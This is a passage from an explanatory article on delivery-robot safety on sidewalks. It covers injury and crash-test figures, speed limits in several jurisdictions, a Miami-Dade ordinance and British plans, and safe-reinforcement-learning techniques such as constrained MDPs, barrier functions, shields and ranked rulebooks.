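| Serious neck injury | Child | 20% |
| Serious head injury | Child | 14% |
| Broken shinbone | Adult | 33% |

*A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that the risks from impact fell below 5% when the robot's and person's speeds differed by less than 1.5 m/s. The other suggested remedy was to use soft, absorbent material on the robot.

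A lower speed therefore prevents some collisions and makes the rest less severe. In the invented example, the fast robot hits 200 people per 100,000 trips and the slow one hits two. If one in three of the fast robot's collisions causes a serious injury, and one in 20 of the slow robot's, then the fast robot causes about 67 serious injuries per 100,000 trips and the slow one causes 0.1.

The 1.5 m/s threshold from the crash tests applies to the relative speed of the robot and the person, but a law can limit only the robot's speed. A child who runs at 2 m/s towards a robot driving at 1.5 m/s hits it at a relative speed of 3.5 m/s, which is faster than the collisions in the table. Paez-Granados and Billard also found that adults and children risked severe head injuries from falling to the ground after a collision. A slow robot can also cause a fall, as happened to Trudy Perez in Tempe.

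Researchers disagree about which measurement best predicts harm. The car industry uses the Head Injury Criterion, which combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. For a constant acceleration of g times gravity over T seconds, it works out as

Head Injury Criterion = T × g^2.5

An acceleration of 60 times gravity for a hundredth of a second scores about 280, and 90 times gravity for the same time scores about 770. The US standard for crash protection in cars, FMVSS 208, sets a maximum of 700 for an adult dummy and 570 for a dummy of a three-year-old. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a study in which researchers considered this criterion unsuitable for robots and instead used contact force as a proxy for broken bones. It also describes earlier tests in which a 200 kg robot hit a child dummy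 at 2 and 6 km/h, with the dummy fixed to a wall so that it could not move away. At 6 km/h that robot carried about 280 joules, five times as much as the slow 50 kg robot.

Newer tests measure force directly. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), researchers drove a cleaning robot at 0.3 m/s into four devices that compress like human tissue. The devices differed in stiffness, so the team could estimate how far the robot would press into different parts of the body before it stopped. They focused on the bumper because the robot's safety function relied on it, not on the camera. The robot also stopped in time for a black cylinder in a test that followed IEC 63327, a safety standard for commercial floor-cleaning machines.

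Standards for other kinds of robot include ISO 13482, for personal care robots, and ISO/TS 15066, for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. A delivery robot that met a factory standard could still be unsafe on a sidewalk. Factory staff can learn how a robot moves and stay out of its way, but a four-year-old can't, and may run at it for fun.

### What the law allows

Legal speed limits for sidewalk robots vary widely. Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, limits them to 6 km/h and restricts their length, width and height. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 lets them travel at up to 12 mph (19 km/h) in pedestrian areas and weigh up to 550 pounds (249 kg) empty. South Korea gives pedestrian status to robots of up to half a ton, according to Wiseman (2026), a journalist who opposes bringing such robots to Britain.

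Britain has no speed limit written for delivery robots, but it has one for other powered machines on pavements (sidewalks). *Reviewing the law for powered mobility devices*, a government consultation, describes the rules for the larger class of mobility scooters and powered wheelchairs, which must have a device that limits them to 4 mph on pavements. The legal classes do not cover anything heavier than 150 kg.

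Miami Beach, Florida, limits sidewalk robots to 8 mph on sidewalks and crosswalks. Miami-Dade County, which includes Miami Beach, considered three limits of its own in 2026. The table applies all these speeds to the invented 50 kg robot, with the same brakes and reaction time as before.

| Limit | Speed | Stopping distance | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | 1.2 m | 69 J |
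| Britain, mobility scooters | 4 mph | 1.3 m | 80 J |
| Miami-Dade proposal, crosswalks | 5 mph | 1.9 m | 125 J |
| Miami-Dade proposal, busy areas | 6 mph | 2.6 m | 180 J |
| Miami Beach | 8 mph | 4.3 m | 320 J |
| Miami-Dade proposal, other sidewalks | 10 mph | 6.3 m | 500 J |
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph | 8.8 m | 719 J |

Paez-Granados and Billard ran their crash tests at just under 7 mph, so the last three limits allow speeds at which a collision could seriously injure a child. A robot at Pennsylvania's maximum weight and speed would have about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, nine times as much as the invented fast robot.

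Many current robots can't reach these limits. Starship's robots travel at about 4 mph and Avride's at up to 5 mph, so the Avride robot that bumped into Li Gordon-Washington in Philadelphia could not have been breaking a 12 mph limit. According to Wiseman, larger robots weigh over 50 kg when loaded and reach 10 mph, while many smaller ones keep to 4 mph when they detect pedestrians.

The delivery company DoorDash introduced a much faster robot, Dot, in 2025. It weighs about 350 pounds (159 kg) and has a top speed of 20 mph, at which its kinetic energy is about 6,300 joules. DoorDash designed it for roads and bike lanes as well as sidewalks, so its top speed is a poor guide to how it drives among pedestrians. A sidewalk speed limit would restrict what Dot can do, whereas Pennsylvania's limit restricts only future models of Starship's robot.

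### Miami-Dade's plan and its cost

Florida law stops cities from banning delivery robots or dictating how many operate, and it gives the robots the rights of a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the Miami Herald reported. Cities and counties can still make safety rules, including speed limits.

Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), introduced in July, covered much more than speed. It would have required robots to yield to pedestrians at all times, stop fully before entering a crosswalk and stay out of school zones at the start and end of the school day. Robots could not have blocked curb ramps or bus stops. Each would have needed geofencing, software that changes what a robot may do based on its location, to enforce the speed limits automatically. Companies would have had to report any injury within 24 hours.

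The ordinance also called for brakes that could bring a robot to an "immediate stop", which no brakes can do. Even if a robot reacted instantly, stopping within a metre from the proposed 10 mph would require braking at 10 m/s², which is at or beyond the grip of most tyres. A required stopping distance would have been easier to test, and it would have tied the permitted speed to the quality of the brakes.

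The plan passed the county's Transportation Committee in October, according to Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026). *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reported in November that it would also restrict idling and where robots could operate. Commissioners expected to take a final vote on 17 November, according to Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026).

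Commissioners learned that the plan would cost more than its fees would bring in, which the county code does not allow, and Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) described the rules as buried. A speed limit alone costs little, but this one came with annual permits, investigations of applicants and a department to run them. Miami Beach has a similar scheme and charges $100 a year per robot. Its rules require robots to yield and forbid them to block wheelchair ramps, according to Miami Today.

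### Britain's plan to legalise pavement robots

Delivery robots already drive on English pavements, although it is unclear whether this is legal. The Highways Act of 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements, and ministers have called it a grey area whether that includes delivery robots, according to *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026). Starship works with Uber Eats in six English towns and cities. A transport minister told Parliament in May 2026 that the government had not approved any of these operations, and that a new legal category for low-speed, zero-emission vehicles was planned (Parallel Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026).

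The government's quicker route is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved businesses may operate for a limited time under relaxed rules. The Regulating for Growth Bill would create the necessary powers. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a government guide, says that officials could pause or stop a trial if risks emerged, and that ministers could make the changes permanent if the evidence showed they were safe and effective. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists giving pavement robots a lawful route to market among the expected uses. The chancellor, John Healey, mentioned pavement robots when he announced the powers in September, and Wiseman expects the law to change as early as 2027.

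The UK Parliament written answer *Delivery Services* (15 July 2026) promises detailed public consultation before any permanent rules and describes the effect on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable, as a key part of the trial. Neither the answer nor the guide gives a speed or weight limit for the robots. Pedestrians already share pavements with mobility scooters at 4 mph, so the same limit would be an obvious choice for robots, although a scooter has a rider who can see and can reverse off a ramp when asked.

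A trial could also produce the injury rate missing from public records, if companies had to report both injuries and distance driven. If officials counted only collisions, they would miss people who stayed at home or walked in the road because of the robots.

### Slower robots, yielding robots or a painted lane?

A city can also control who gives way, how many robots use a sidewalk and where on it they drive. In the draft paper *Under What Conditions Does Dedicated Space for Sidewalk Delivery Robots Outperform Shared Space?*, Tan and Guan built a computer model to compare three arrangements on a 50-metre stretch of sidewalk.

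In the first scenario, robots share the sidewalk with pedestrians and drive at 1.79 m/s (4 mph). In the second, managed sharing, they drive at no more than 1.0 m/s and stop whenever a pedestrian is within 1.5 metres to the side, and at most 15 robots use the sidewalk each hour. In the third, the city paints a lane 0.8 metres wide for the robots. In the model, 30% of pedestrians are assumed to step into this lane when the rest of the sidewalk is congested.

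The model uses the numbers of robots and pedestrians and the width of the sidewalk to estimate how often they meet. For each meeting, it draws a post-encroachment time from a distribution that Tan and Guan fitted to the 201 encounters filmed by Gehrke and colleagues. A time of three seconds or less counts as a conflict. The preferred arrangement is the one with the fewest conflicts, provided it delays people with reduced mobility at most two seconds longer than managed sharing does.

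Managed sharing came out best in 46% of all the combinations of sidewalk width, crowding and robot traffic, the painted lane in 33%, and unmanaged sharing in 21%. Sidewalk width strongly affected the results.

| Sidewalk width | Unmanaged sharing best | Managed sharing best | Painted lane best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 25.7% | 51.4% | 22.9% |
| 3.0 m | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| 4.2 m | 20.0% | 37.1% | 42.9% |

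The pattern makes sense from the sidewalk widths alone. A lane leaves pedestrians 3.4 metres on the widest sidewalk but only one metre on the narrowest, and two wheelchairs need about one and a half metres to pass each other. Close to the boundary between managed sharing and a lane, the winning arrangement came first in only 40% to 46% of the model's random draws, so a narrow win there is weak evidence that one arrangement is better.

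Tan and Guan also tested each part of managed sharing alone, on a three-metre sidewalk with 15 robots an hour. Yielding reduced conflicts by 29% and the limit on numbers reduced them by 32%, but the speed limit increased them by 21%. Tan and Guan attribute the increase to the extra time robots spend on the sidewalk. A robot at 1.0 m/s takes 50 seconds to cover the stretch instead of 28, so it can meet more people.

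There are reasons to doubt these figures. The volume limit was 15 robots an hour and the test used 15 robots an hour, so the limit should have made no difference. Tan and Guan call yielding the most effective single measure, although their figure for the volume limit is slightly better. Their printed formula for the number of meetings does not include the robot's speed, so it can't produce the effect they describe.

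The effect may still be real at very low speeds. Suppose half the pedestrians walk in each direction. A slower robot meets more oncoming people during its trip but overtakes fewer. As long as it is faster than the walkers, these changes cancel out and the number of meetings stays the same. Below walking speed, people start to overtake the robot, and the number of meetings rises in proportion to

walking speed ÷ robot speed

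If people walk at 1.34 m/s, the model's figure for an uncrowded sidewalk, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s has 34% more meetings with them than one moving at walking speed. Slowing a robot from 4 m/s to 1.5 m/s would add no meetings. The warning therefore applies to limits well below walking pace, and every limit in the earlier table is above walking pace.

Conflicts in this model are also close encounters, not injuries. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s has 31% of the kinetic energy it would have at 1.79 m/s. A city might reasonably accept 21% more conflicts in exchange for gentler collisions, though the people who had to dodge more often might disagree.

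In the model, robots always yield. When Tan and Guan had them yield only 70% of the time, conflicts under managed sharing rose by 22%. Software can make a robot yield only to people it detects, and a robot rewarded for speed loses points every time it stops. The model also leaves out crossings and driveways, where robots meet traffic. Most of the documented collisions happened there or in a bike lane.

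### Driving at the limit

A speed limit gives the robot no reason to be careful below it. If the robot loses a point for every second it takes, its best speed is the highest one allowed, so a robot limited to 1.5 m/s will drive that fast both past a school gate and across an empty square.

A limit can even make the robot less willing to go round people. Suppose a group is blocking the sidewalk and the way round them adds nine metres. That costs 2.25 seconds at 4 m/s but 6 seconds at 1.5 m/s. If the robot drives straight at the group instead, it loses nothing when they move and 10 seconds when they don't. With y as the chance that they move, driving straight is the better choice when

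10 × (1 − y) < 9 ÷ v

At 4 m/s, the robot pushes through the group only if it estimates at least a 77.5% chance that people will step aside. At 1.5 m/s, a 40% chance is enough. These numbers are invented, and a slow robot pushing people aside is safer than a fast one, but the speed limit makes the robot more likely to push.

No single speed limit suits a whole route either. If a doorway opens straight onto the sidewalk, the robot may not see a person until they are half a metre away. At the 1.5 m/s limit, it travels almost that far before it starts to brake, so it hits them at about 1.4 m/s. To stop in time, it would have to approach the door at about 0.9 m/s. On an empty path with a clear view, the same limit adds 167 seconds to the invented trip without protecting anyone. A limit that varied with what the robot could see would suit both places better, but it would be harder for an outsider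 to check.

Some harm does not depend on speed. Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user in England, collided with a Starship robot at a dropped kerb, the ramp where a pavement meets the road. Starship says she moved into the robot's path, and it accused Living Streets, the charity that published the video, of editing it selectively. Green replied that dropped kerbs are there for wheelchair users and that she can't choose to avoid them, as Warnes reports. Whichever account is right, a lower speed limit would not settle who should have had use of the ramp, and a robot can obey any speed limit while parked on a ramp and blocking it.

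Cyclists present another problem because they are usually faster than the robot. A robot 70 cm long needs to travel 2.2 metres to clear a bike lane 1.5 metres wide. At 4 m/s, this takes about half a second, during which a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 3 metres. At 1.5 m/s, it takes about a second and a half, and the cyclist covers 8 metres. The slower robot can stop more easily at the edge of the lane, but if it misjudges the cyclist and enters anyway, it stays in the way for longer. A lower limit might therefore have done little for Conor Shannon, the cyclist in Jersey City.

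### Why outsiders can enforce a speed limit

The best argument for a speed limit is that an officer can enforce it without understanding the robot. The officer can film the robot crossing ten metres of marked sidewalk. If it takes less than 5.6 seconds, it is going faster than 4 mph. The officer would need the company's design documents and software logs to find out whether the robot's objective gives enough weight to pedestrians.

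A speed limit also reduces harm when the robot's objective leaves people out, its training was inadequate or its camera misses a child in a grey coat, because a collision at 1.5 m/s will usually do less damage than one at 4 m/s. A collision penalty, by contrast, works only as well as the robot's estimate of the risk. Engineers can build the speed limit into the motor controller, as makers of British mobility scooters do, so that the route-planning software cannot exceed it even when going faster would score better.

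Rules against blocking ramps or forcing pedestrians aside are harder to enforce than a speed limit, because somebody has to see the robot block the ramp or notice that a pedestrian stopped so that the robot didn't have to. Miami-Dade's ordinance would have set the same $250 fine for a first offence of speeding or blocking a ramp. A camera can catch speeding, but a wheelchair user who finds a robot on the ramp has to record its identification number and work out which office to call, and the robot may drive off before anyone comes.

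## What changes when safety is a constraint rather than a cost?

A speed limit applies no matter how much the robot would gain by breaking it. Designers can treat harm the same way, by limiting it instead of penalizing it. How well this protects people depends on whether the limit applies to an average over many trips or to every moment of every trip.

### A budget for collisions

The usual way to limit average harm is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the robot does. The constrained version keeps two totals for each trip, a reward R and a cost C, and looks for the policy that will

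maximise average R, provided that average C ≤ d

where d is the budget. Most methods of safe reinforcement learning limit the average in this way, according to Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

Suppose a city allows the hypothetical sidewalk robot one collision per 10,000 trips. R is minus the trip time in seconds, C is the number of collisions, and the limit d is 0.0001. At 4 m/s the robot causes 0.002 collisions per trip, 20 times the limit. At 1.5 m/s it causes 0.00002, a fifth of the limit.

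If these are its only two speeds, a robot that always drove slowly would leave most of the budget unused and gain nothing for doing so. The best policy therefore drives fast on a share q of trips, chosen so that

0.002 × q + 0.00002 × (1 − q) = 0.0001

This gives a q of about 0.04, so the robot drives fast on about 4% of its trips. That uses the whole budget and cuts the average trip from 267 seconds to 260. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day would make about 40 of them at 4 m/s, and those 40 would cause four out of five of its collisions.

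Adding a middle speed of 2.5 m/s, with 20 collisions per 100,000 trips, would change the answer. The robot could meet the same collision limit by driving at 2.5 m/s on 44% of trips and slowly on the rest. It would never drive at 4 m/s, and its average trip would take 219 seconds.

### How the algorithm finds the penalty

A computer can solve such a small problem exactly when it knows all the risks. A robot in training has to discover them, so designers often use the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint back into a penalty. The robot maximises

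R − λ × (C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of points it loses per collision. The multiplier is a penalty weight, but the algorithm sets it. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) gives the adjustment as

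new λ = λ + η × (C − d), or 0 if that is negative

where η sets the size of the step. The multiplier rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.

Here is the method applied to the two-speed robot, with an η of 10 million and a robot that finds the best speed for each multiplier immediately:

| Round | Multiplier | Best speed | Compared with the budget | Change in the multiplier |
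|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 m/s | 0.0019 over | +19,000 |
| 5 | 76,000 | 4 m/s | 0.0019 over | +19,000 |
| 6 | 95,000 | 1.5 m/s | 0.00008 under | −800 |
| 20 | 83,800 | 4 m/s | 0.0019 over | +19,000 |
| 21 | 102,800 | 1.5 m/s | 0.00008 under | −800 |
| 45 | 83,600 | 4 m/s | 0.0019 over | +19,000 |

The robot switches speed whenever the multiplier crosses about 84,000, the penalty that an engineer would otherwise have to work out by hand. One fast round raises the multiplier as much as about 24 slow rounds lower it, so the robot drives fast in 4% of rounds.

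The average over all rounds meets the budget, but no single round's policy meets it exactly. A company that stopped training at round 20 would get a robot that always drives fast. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, but they can also be unstable. Tetteh and Fleming trained a simulated walking robot with a multiplier that reacted to recent costs. The robot scored 2,715 partway through training and −628 at the end, while three runs with a fixed multiplier averaged 2,656.

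*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a high multiplier at the end of training means the robot is giving up a lot of reward to reduce the cost. In the two-speed example, halving the budget would add 0.00005 × 84,000, or about four seconds, to the average trip.

The algorithm relies on an estimate of the risk, as a fixed penalty does. If the simulator produced a tenth of the real number of collisions, the robot would drive fast on about half its trips and hit ten times as many people as the budget allows. Checking on real streets that the robot stays within the budget would take a long time. As a rule of thumb, after a run of trips with no collisions, the highest plausible collision rate is three divided by the number of trips, so a company would need 30,000 trips without a single collision to show that the robot was within the budget.

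### Safe on average, reckless on some trips

The 24 slow trips that balance the average do nothing to protect the 20 people who meet the robot on a fast trip. Each of them faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of being hit, the same as with the speed-only robot. A robot that knew which deliveries were late could also save its fast trips for those, rather than choosing them at random.

Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 of 100 runs have no cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one run in ten has a cost four times the budget. They therefore also measure the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk.

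The tests used standard simulated tasks with a limit of 25 safety violations over as many as 1,000 time steps. In three navigation tasks, policies trained with five common algorithms had 4.4 to 18.2 times that many violations in their worst tenth of runs. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, but some stayed within it and still had very bad runs. One averaged 20 violations but reached 204 in its worst tenth, and another averaged 8 but reached 76.

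Stricter constraints did not fix this. Across 38 training runs with four kinds of tighter limit, the robots achieved less and less of the task while the worst runs stayed far over budget. The same researchers had more success with simulated walking robots whose only constraint was a speed limit. On three of four walking tasks, their own method kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run, but it did not achieve this on any of four navigation tasks.

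These results suggest that a method can control the worst runs only if the robot can often be safe and successful in the same run. Such runs were common for the walking robots and rare among dense hazards. But all the successes were on one kind of task and all the failures on the other, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the results. They still fit the practical case for speed limits, since a robot can always obey a speed limit by slowing down, while keeping clear of hazards also depends on where they are.

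In the two-speed example, it would help to limit the average collision risk of the riskiest tenth of trips. Under the 4% policy, that tenth averages eight times the budget. Holding it to the budget would cut fast trips from 4% to 0.4% of all trips. To stop fast trips altogether, the city would have to apply the limit to every trip.

### Limits that hold at every moment

Even a limit on each trip allows a dangerous moment if the rest of the trip is quiet. Control engineers use stricter conditions that apply continuously. One of these, the control barrier function, is a number h calculated from the robot's situation, which is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the requirement, which in its simplest form is

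rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. A robot that is far from danger may approach it quickly. As h falls, the permitted rate of approach falls too, and at zero the robot may not get any closer. A robot that starts safe and always meets the condition therefore stays safe.

Suppose h is the distance to a stationary person minus half a metre, and α is 1 per second. The condition then limits the robot's speed towards the person, in metres per second, to the distance in metres minus 0.5. At three metres the robot may approach at up to 2.5 m/s, at one metre at up to 0.5 m/s, and at half a metre it may not approach at all.

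A safety filter applies this condition to an ordinary planner. Many times a second, it replaces the planner's command with the closest command that meets the condition. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the person is two metres away, and then slows the robot. The planner could keep its speed-only objective, because the filter would stop the robot from acting on it near people.

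The robot must be physically able to meet the condition. If α were 3, a robot approaching at 1.5 m/s would start to slow much later and would need to brake at 4.5 m/s². The robot in this example can brake at only 2 m/s², so it would run past the half-metre line. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, covers such actuator limits separately.

A shield does a similar job for separate choices, such as whether to enter a crossing. It checks each action against a written safety rule and overrides any that would break it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows that a shield can work without knowing how the learning algorithm makes its choices. In most of the paper's experiments, the robot or program also learned better with a shield. The main drawback is that the designer needs at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

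Both methods depend on what the robot detects. A shield that forbade the Tallinn robot to cross on red would still have let it cross if the shield had relied on the same misread traffic light. A filter can also keep a robot from finishing its trip. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a controller that would otherwise reach its goal can, once filtered, stop somewhere else or circle endlessly. For example, if a person is standing exactly between the robot and its goal, the safe command closest to "straight ahead" is to keep going straight but slow down, and eventually stop.

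### Two metres from a person

The stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed near a stationary person. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the hypothetical robot can stop within two metres when travelling at up to 2.3 m/s.

People also move while the robot is stopping. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer (2013), in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, added this to the condition. If the robot does not speed up during its reaction time t, it is safe when

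gap > v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + V × (t + v ÷ a)

Here v is the robot's speed, a its braking rate and V the highest speed at which anyone might approach. The last term is how far that person could travel before the robot came to rest. With a gap of two metres, the formula gives these limits:

| Who is two metres ahead | Speed towards the robot | Highest safe speed for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone standing still | 0 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
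| Someone walking | 1.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| A child running | 3 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| A cyclist | 5.6 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

On wet leaves that halve the braking rate, the limit for the person walking falls from 1.2 m/s to about 0.8 m/s.

Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem-proving program to check that a robot following this rule from a safe start never drives into anyone. They also proved versions for a robot that is unsure of its position or has weaker brakes than expected. In those cases, the robot has to keep a larger gap, based on the largest error it might make.

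The guarantee holds even if people turn, stop or walk straight at the robot, as long as they never move faster than V, a speed the designer must choose. If V is 1.4 m/s, the proof doesn't cover a running child, but if it is 5.6 m/s, the robot can barely move with anyone nearby. The robot must also detect everyone it might hit, and the proof doesn't cover someone who steps out of a doorway half a metre away.

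The guarantee is also narrow. Mitsch and colleagues call it passive safety, because people may still run into the robot once it has stopped. They note that such a robot could stop where a collision has become unavoidable. For example, a robot that pulled out into a bike lane and stopped just before a cyclist hit it would be passively safe.

They therefore proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot also leaves the other person enough room to stop. This adds

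V × τ + V² ÷ (2b)

to the gap, where τ is the person's reaction time and b is how hard they can brake. For a cyclist at 20 km/h who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s², the extra distance is 10.7 metres. The designer now has to assume something about the person's attention and brakes as well as their speed, and the guarantee fails for a cyclist who is looking at a phone.

Another approach, conformal prediction, replaces the assumed top speed with evidence about how people have moved. The designer measures how far past predictions were from where people went and uses those errors to set the margin. If 95% of people ended up within 40 cm of where the software had predicted, the robot would keep 40 cm clear around each predicted position. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) and *CoCoNav* (2026) apply conformal methods to robots in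 crowds. The margins are smaller than a worst-case rule would need, but they fail for a known share of predictions and may fail more often where people behave differently from those in the data.

### Ranked rules

A filter that enforces a single rule doesn't help when two rules conflict. If a van blocks the sidewalk, the robot may have to choose between squeezing past a pedestrian and entering a bike lane. With penalties, the choice would depend on their weights, and a long enough delay could outweigh either penalty.

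A rulebook ranks the rules instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for self-driving cars at nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a course of action violates it. When the rules are in a strict order, the robot compares its options on the highest rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. If safety ranks above delay, the robot will not accept even a slightly worse safety violation to save an hour.

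Here are three invented options for the robot behind the van:

| Option | Blocked? | Too close to a pedestrian by | Time in the bike lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | Yes | 0 cm | 0 s | 300 s |
| Squeeze past on the sidewalk | No | 40 cm | 0 s | 5 s |
| Go round by the bike lane | No | 0 cm | 4 s | 12 s |

If the rules to keep clear of the pedestrian and stay out of the bike lane rank highest, the robot waits. If the top rule is not to stay blocked, the robot goes around the pedestrian, and the second rule determines its path. It enters the bike lane if the second rule is to keep clear of the pedestrian, and squeezes past if the second rule is to stay out of the bike lane. Censi and colleagues found the same pattern with a car passing a parked vehicle. The car crossed the lane line or passed close to the vehicle, depending on which rule ranked higher. Both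 of their rulebooks put not being blocked at the top, which is sensible for a car behind a parked vehicle but would be dangerous for a robot behind a pedestrian.

A rulebook can rank a robot's options even when every option breaks a rule. Censi and colleagues say that an agent whose options are all catastrophic must still choose the least bad one, so they advise against rules that record only whether a violation occurred. Their example collision rule measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can. Uber's engineers had designed the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg not to brake as hard as it could when a collision was unavoidable.

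Choosing the order of the rules can be an ethical decision. In another test by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking protected the company from blame but led to a faster collision.

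Censi and colleagues argue that national rules, not engineers, should set such priorities, after public debate. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. The right order of priorities may also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests with ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress ahead of keeping to its side of the road.

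Strict ranking can make a robot absurdly cautious when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that ranked collision risk first would accept any delay to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk to half that, so it would never leave the depot. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, solves this by giving each rule a threshold:

excess risk = risk − threshold, or 0 if that is negative

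All options with a risk below the threshold count as equally safe, and the next rule decides between them. With a threshold of one collision per 10,000 trips, the slow trip in the running example is below the threshold and the fast trip is well above it, so the robot drives slowly however late it is.

Each rule also needs a measure of risk, such as the average, the worst case or the average of the worst tenth. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks whole policies instead of single paths, so the choice of measure matters. If the rule used a policy's average risk, the robot that drives fast on 4% of its trips would pass again, whereas a worst-case measure over trips would exclude it.

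Ranked rules can also lead a robot to rely on people getting out of its way. Wongpiromsarn's method for ranking paths accounts for how people will respond to each one. If the robot expects a group to step aside, it will predict that driving at them won't cause a collision, so the collision rule won't stop it. The designer would need to add a rule against making people move and rank it above the rule against delay.

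### Robots that freeze

The main objection to strict constraints is that in a dense crowd every movement may break one. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. The robot stops, or makes needless manoeuvres to avoid people.

In a crowd, the condition for a person walking towards the robot can bring it almost to a halt. If people stand at random with one person per square metre, the nearest is on average half a metre away. With V at 1.4 m/s, the robot may then drive at about 0.08 m/s, even ignoring the space people take up, and the 400-metre trip would take almost an hour and a half. When anyone is within 42 cm, no speed above zero is safe, because the person could cover that distance before the robot began to brake.

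Predicting people's movements more accurately would let a planner keep less space clear, but Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), argues that this isn't enough. Even if a robot could predict exactly where each person will walk, it would find no gap between several people approaching shoulder to shoulder. It would try to go all the way round them, although they would have let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. Trautman concludes that the problem is predicting each person separately, as if nobody would react to the robot.

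Trautman's alternative predicts people's paths and the robot's path together. The model starts with the likely paths of each person and the robot, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close at the same moment. In the most probable combination, everyone gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, observes what people do and calculates again.

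In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested planners for a robot that had to cross six metres of crowded floor in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They completed 488 runs over about three months. Near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, based on the dynamic window method, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. Mitsch and colleagues later proved the safety of that method, so a method that can guarantee safety may still be of little use in a crowd.

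The conditions probably made cooperation easier, because an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and signs at the doors warned people about it. The first version was also nearly invisible in a crowd, so the team made it taller and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People who can't step aside quickly may not make as much room as the model predicts.

Researchers have recently tried to train robots not to freeze. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space three metres square, then tested it with up to 21. They compared it with SARL, the older learning method, and with ORCA, a planner that picks only velocities it calculates to be collision-free and assumes that each party does part of the avoiding. ORCA was given everyone's exact position and velocity, information the trained robot did not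 have. The table gives the share of runs in which each robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

| Pedestrians | New method | ORCA | SARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 96.2% | 95.2% | 47.0% |
| 15 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 34.0% |
| 19 | 93.6% | 83.6% | 16.6% |
| 21 | 86.4% | 74.8% | 9.8% |

The new robot reached its goal in more than 98% of runs and stood still less than 1% of the time, whereas ORCA froze more often as the crowd grew. But in the densest crowd, the robot collided in about one run in eight. Zhang and colleagues trained it with penalties rather than a strict limit, and they reduced the penalty for closeness when many people were near. Part of the robot's success came from this reduction, which in effect kept it moving by letting it pass closer to people. Without it, the robot succeeded in 80.4% of runs with 21 pedestrians.

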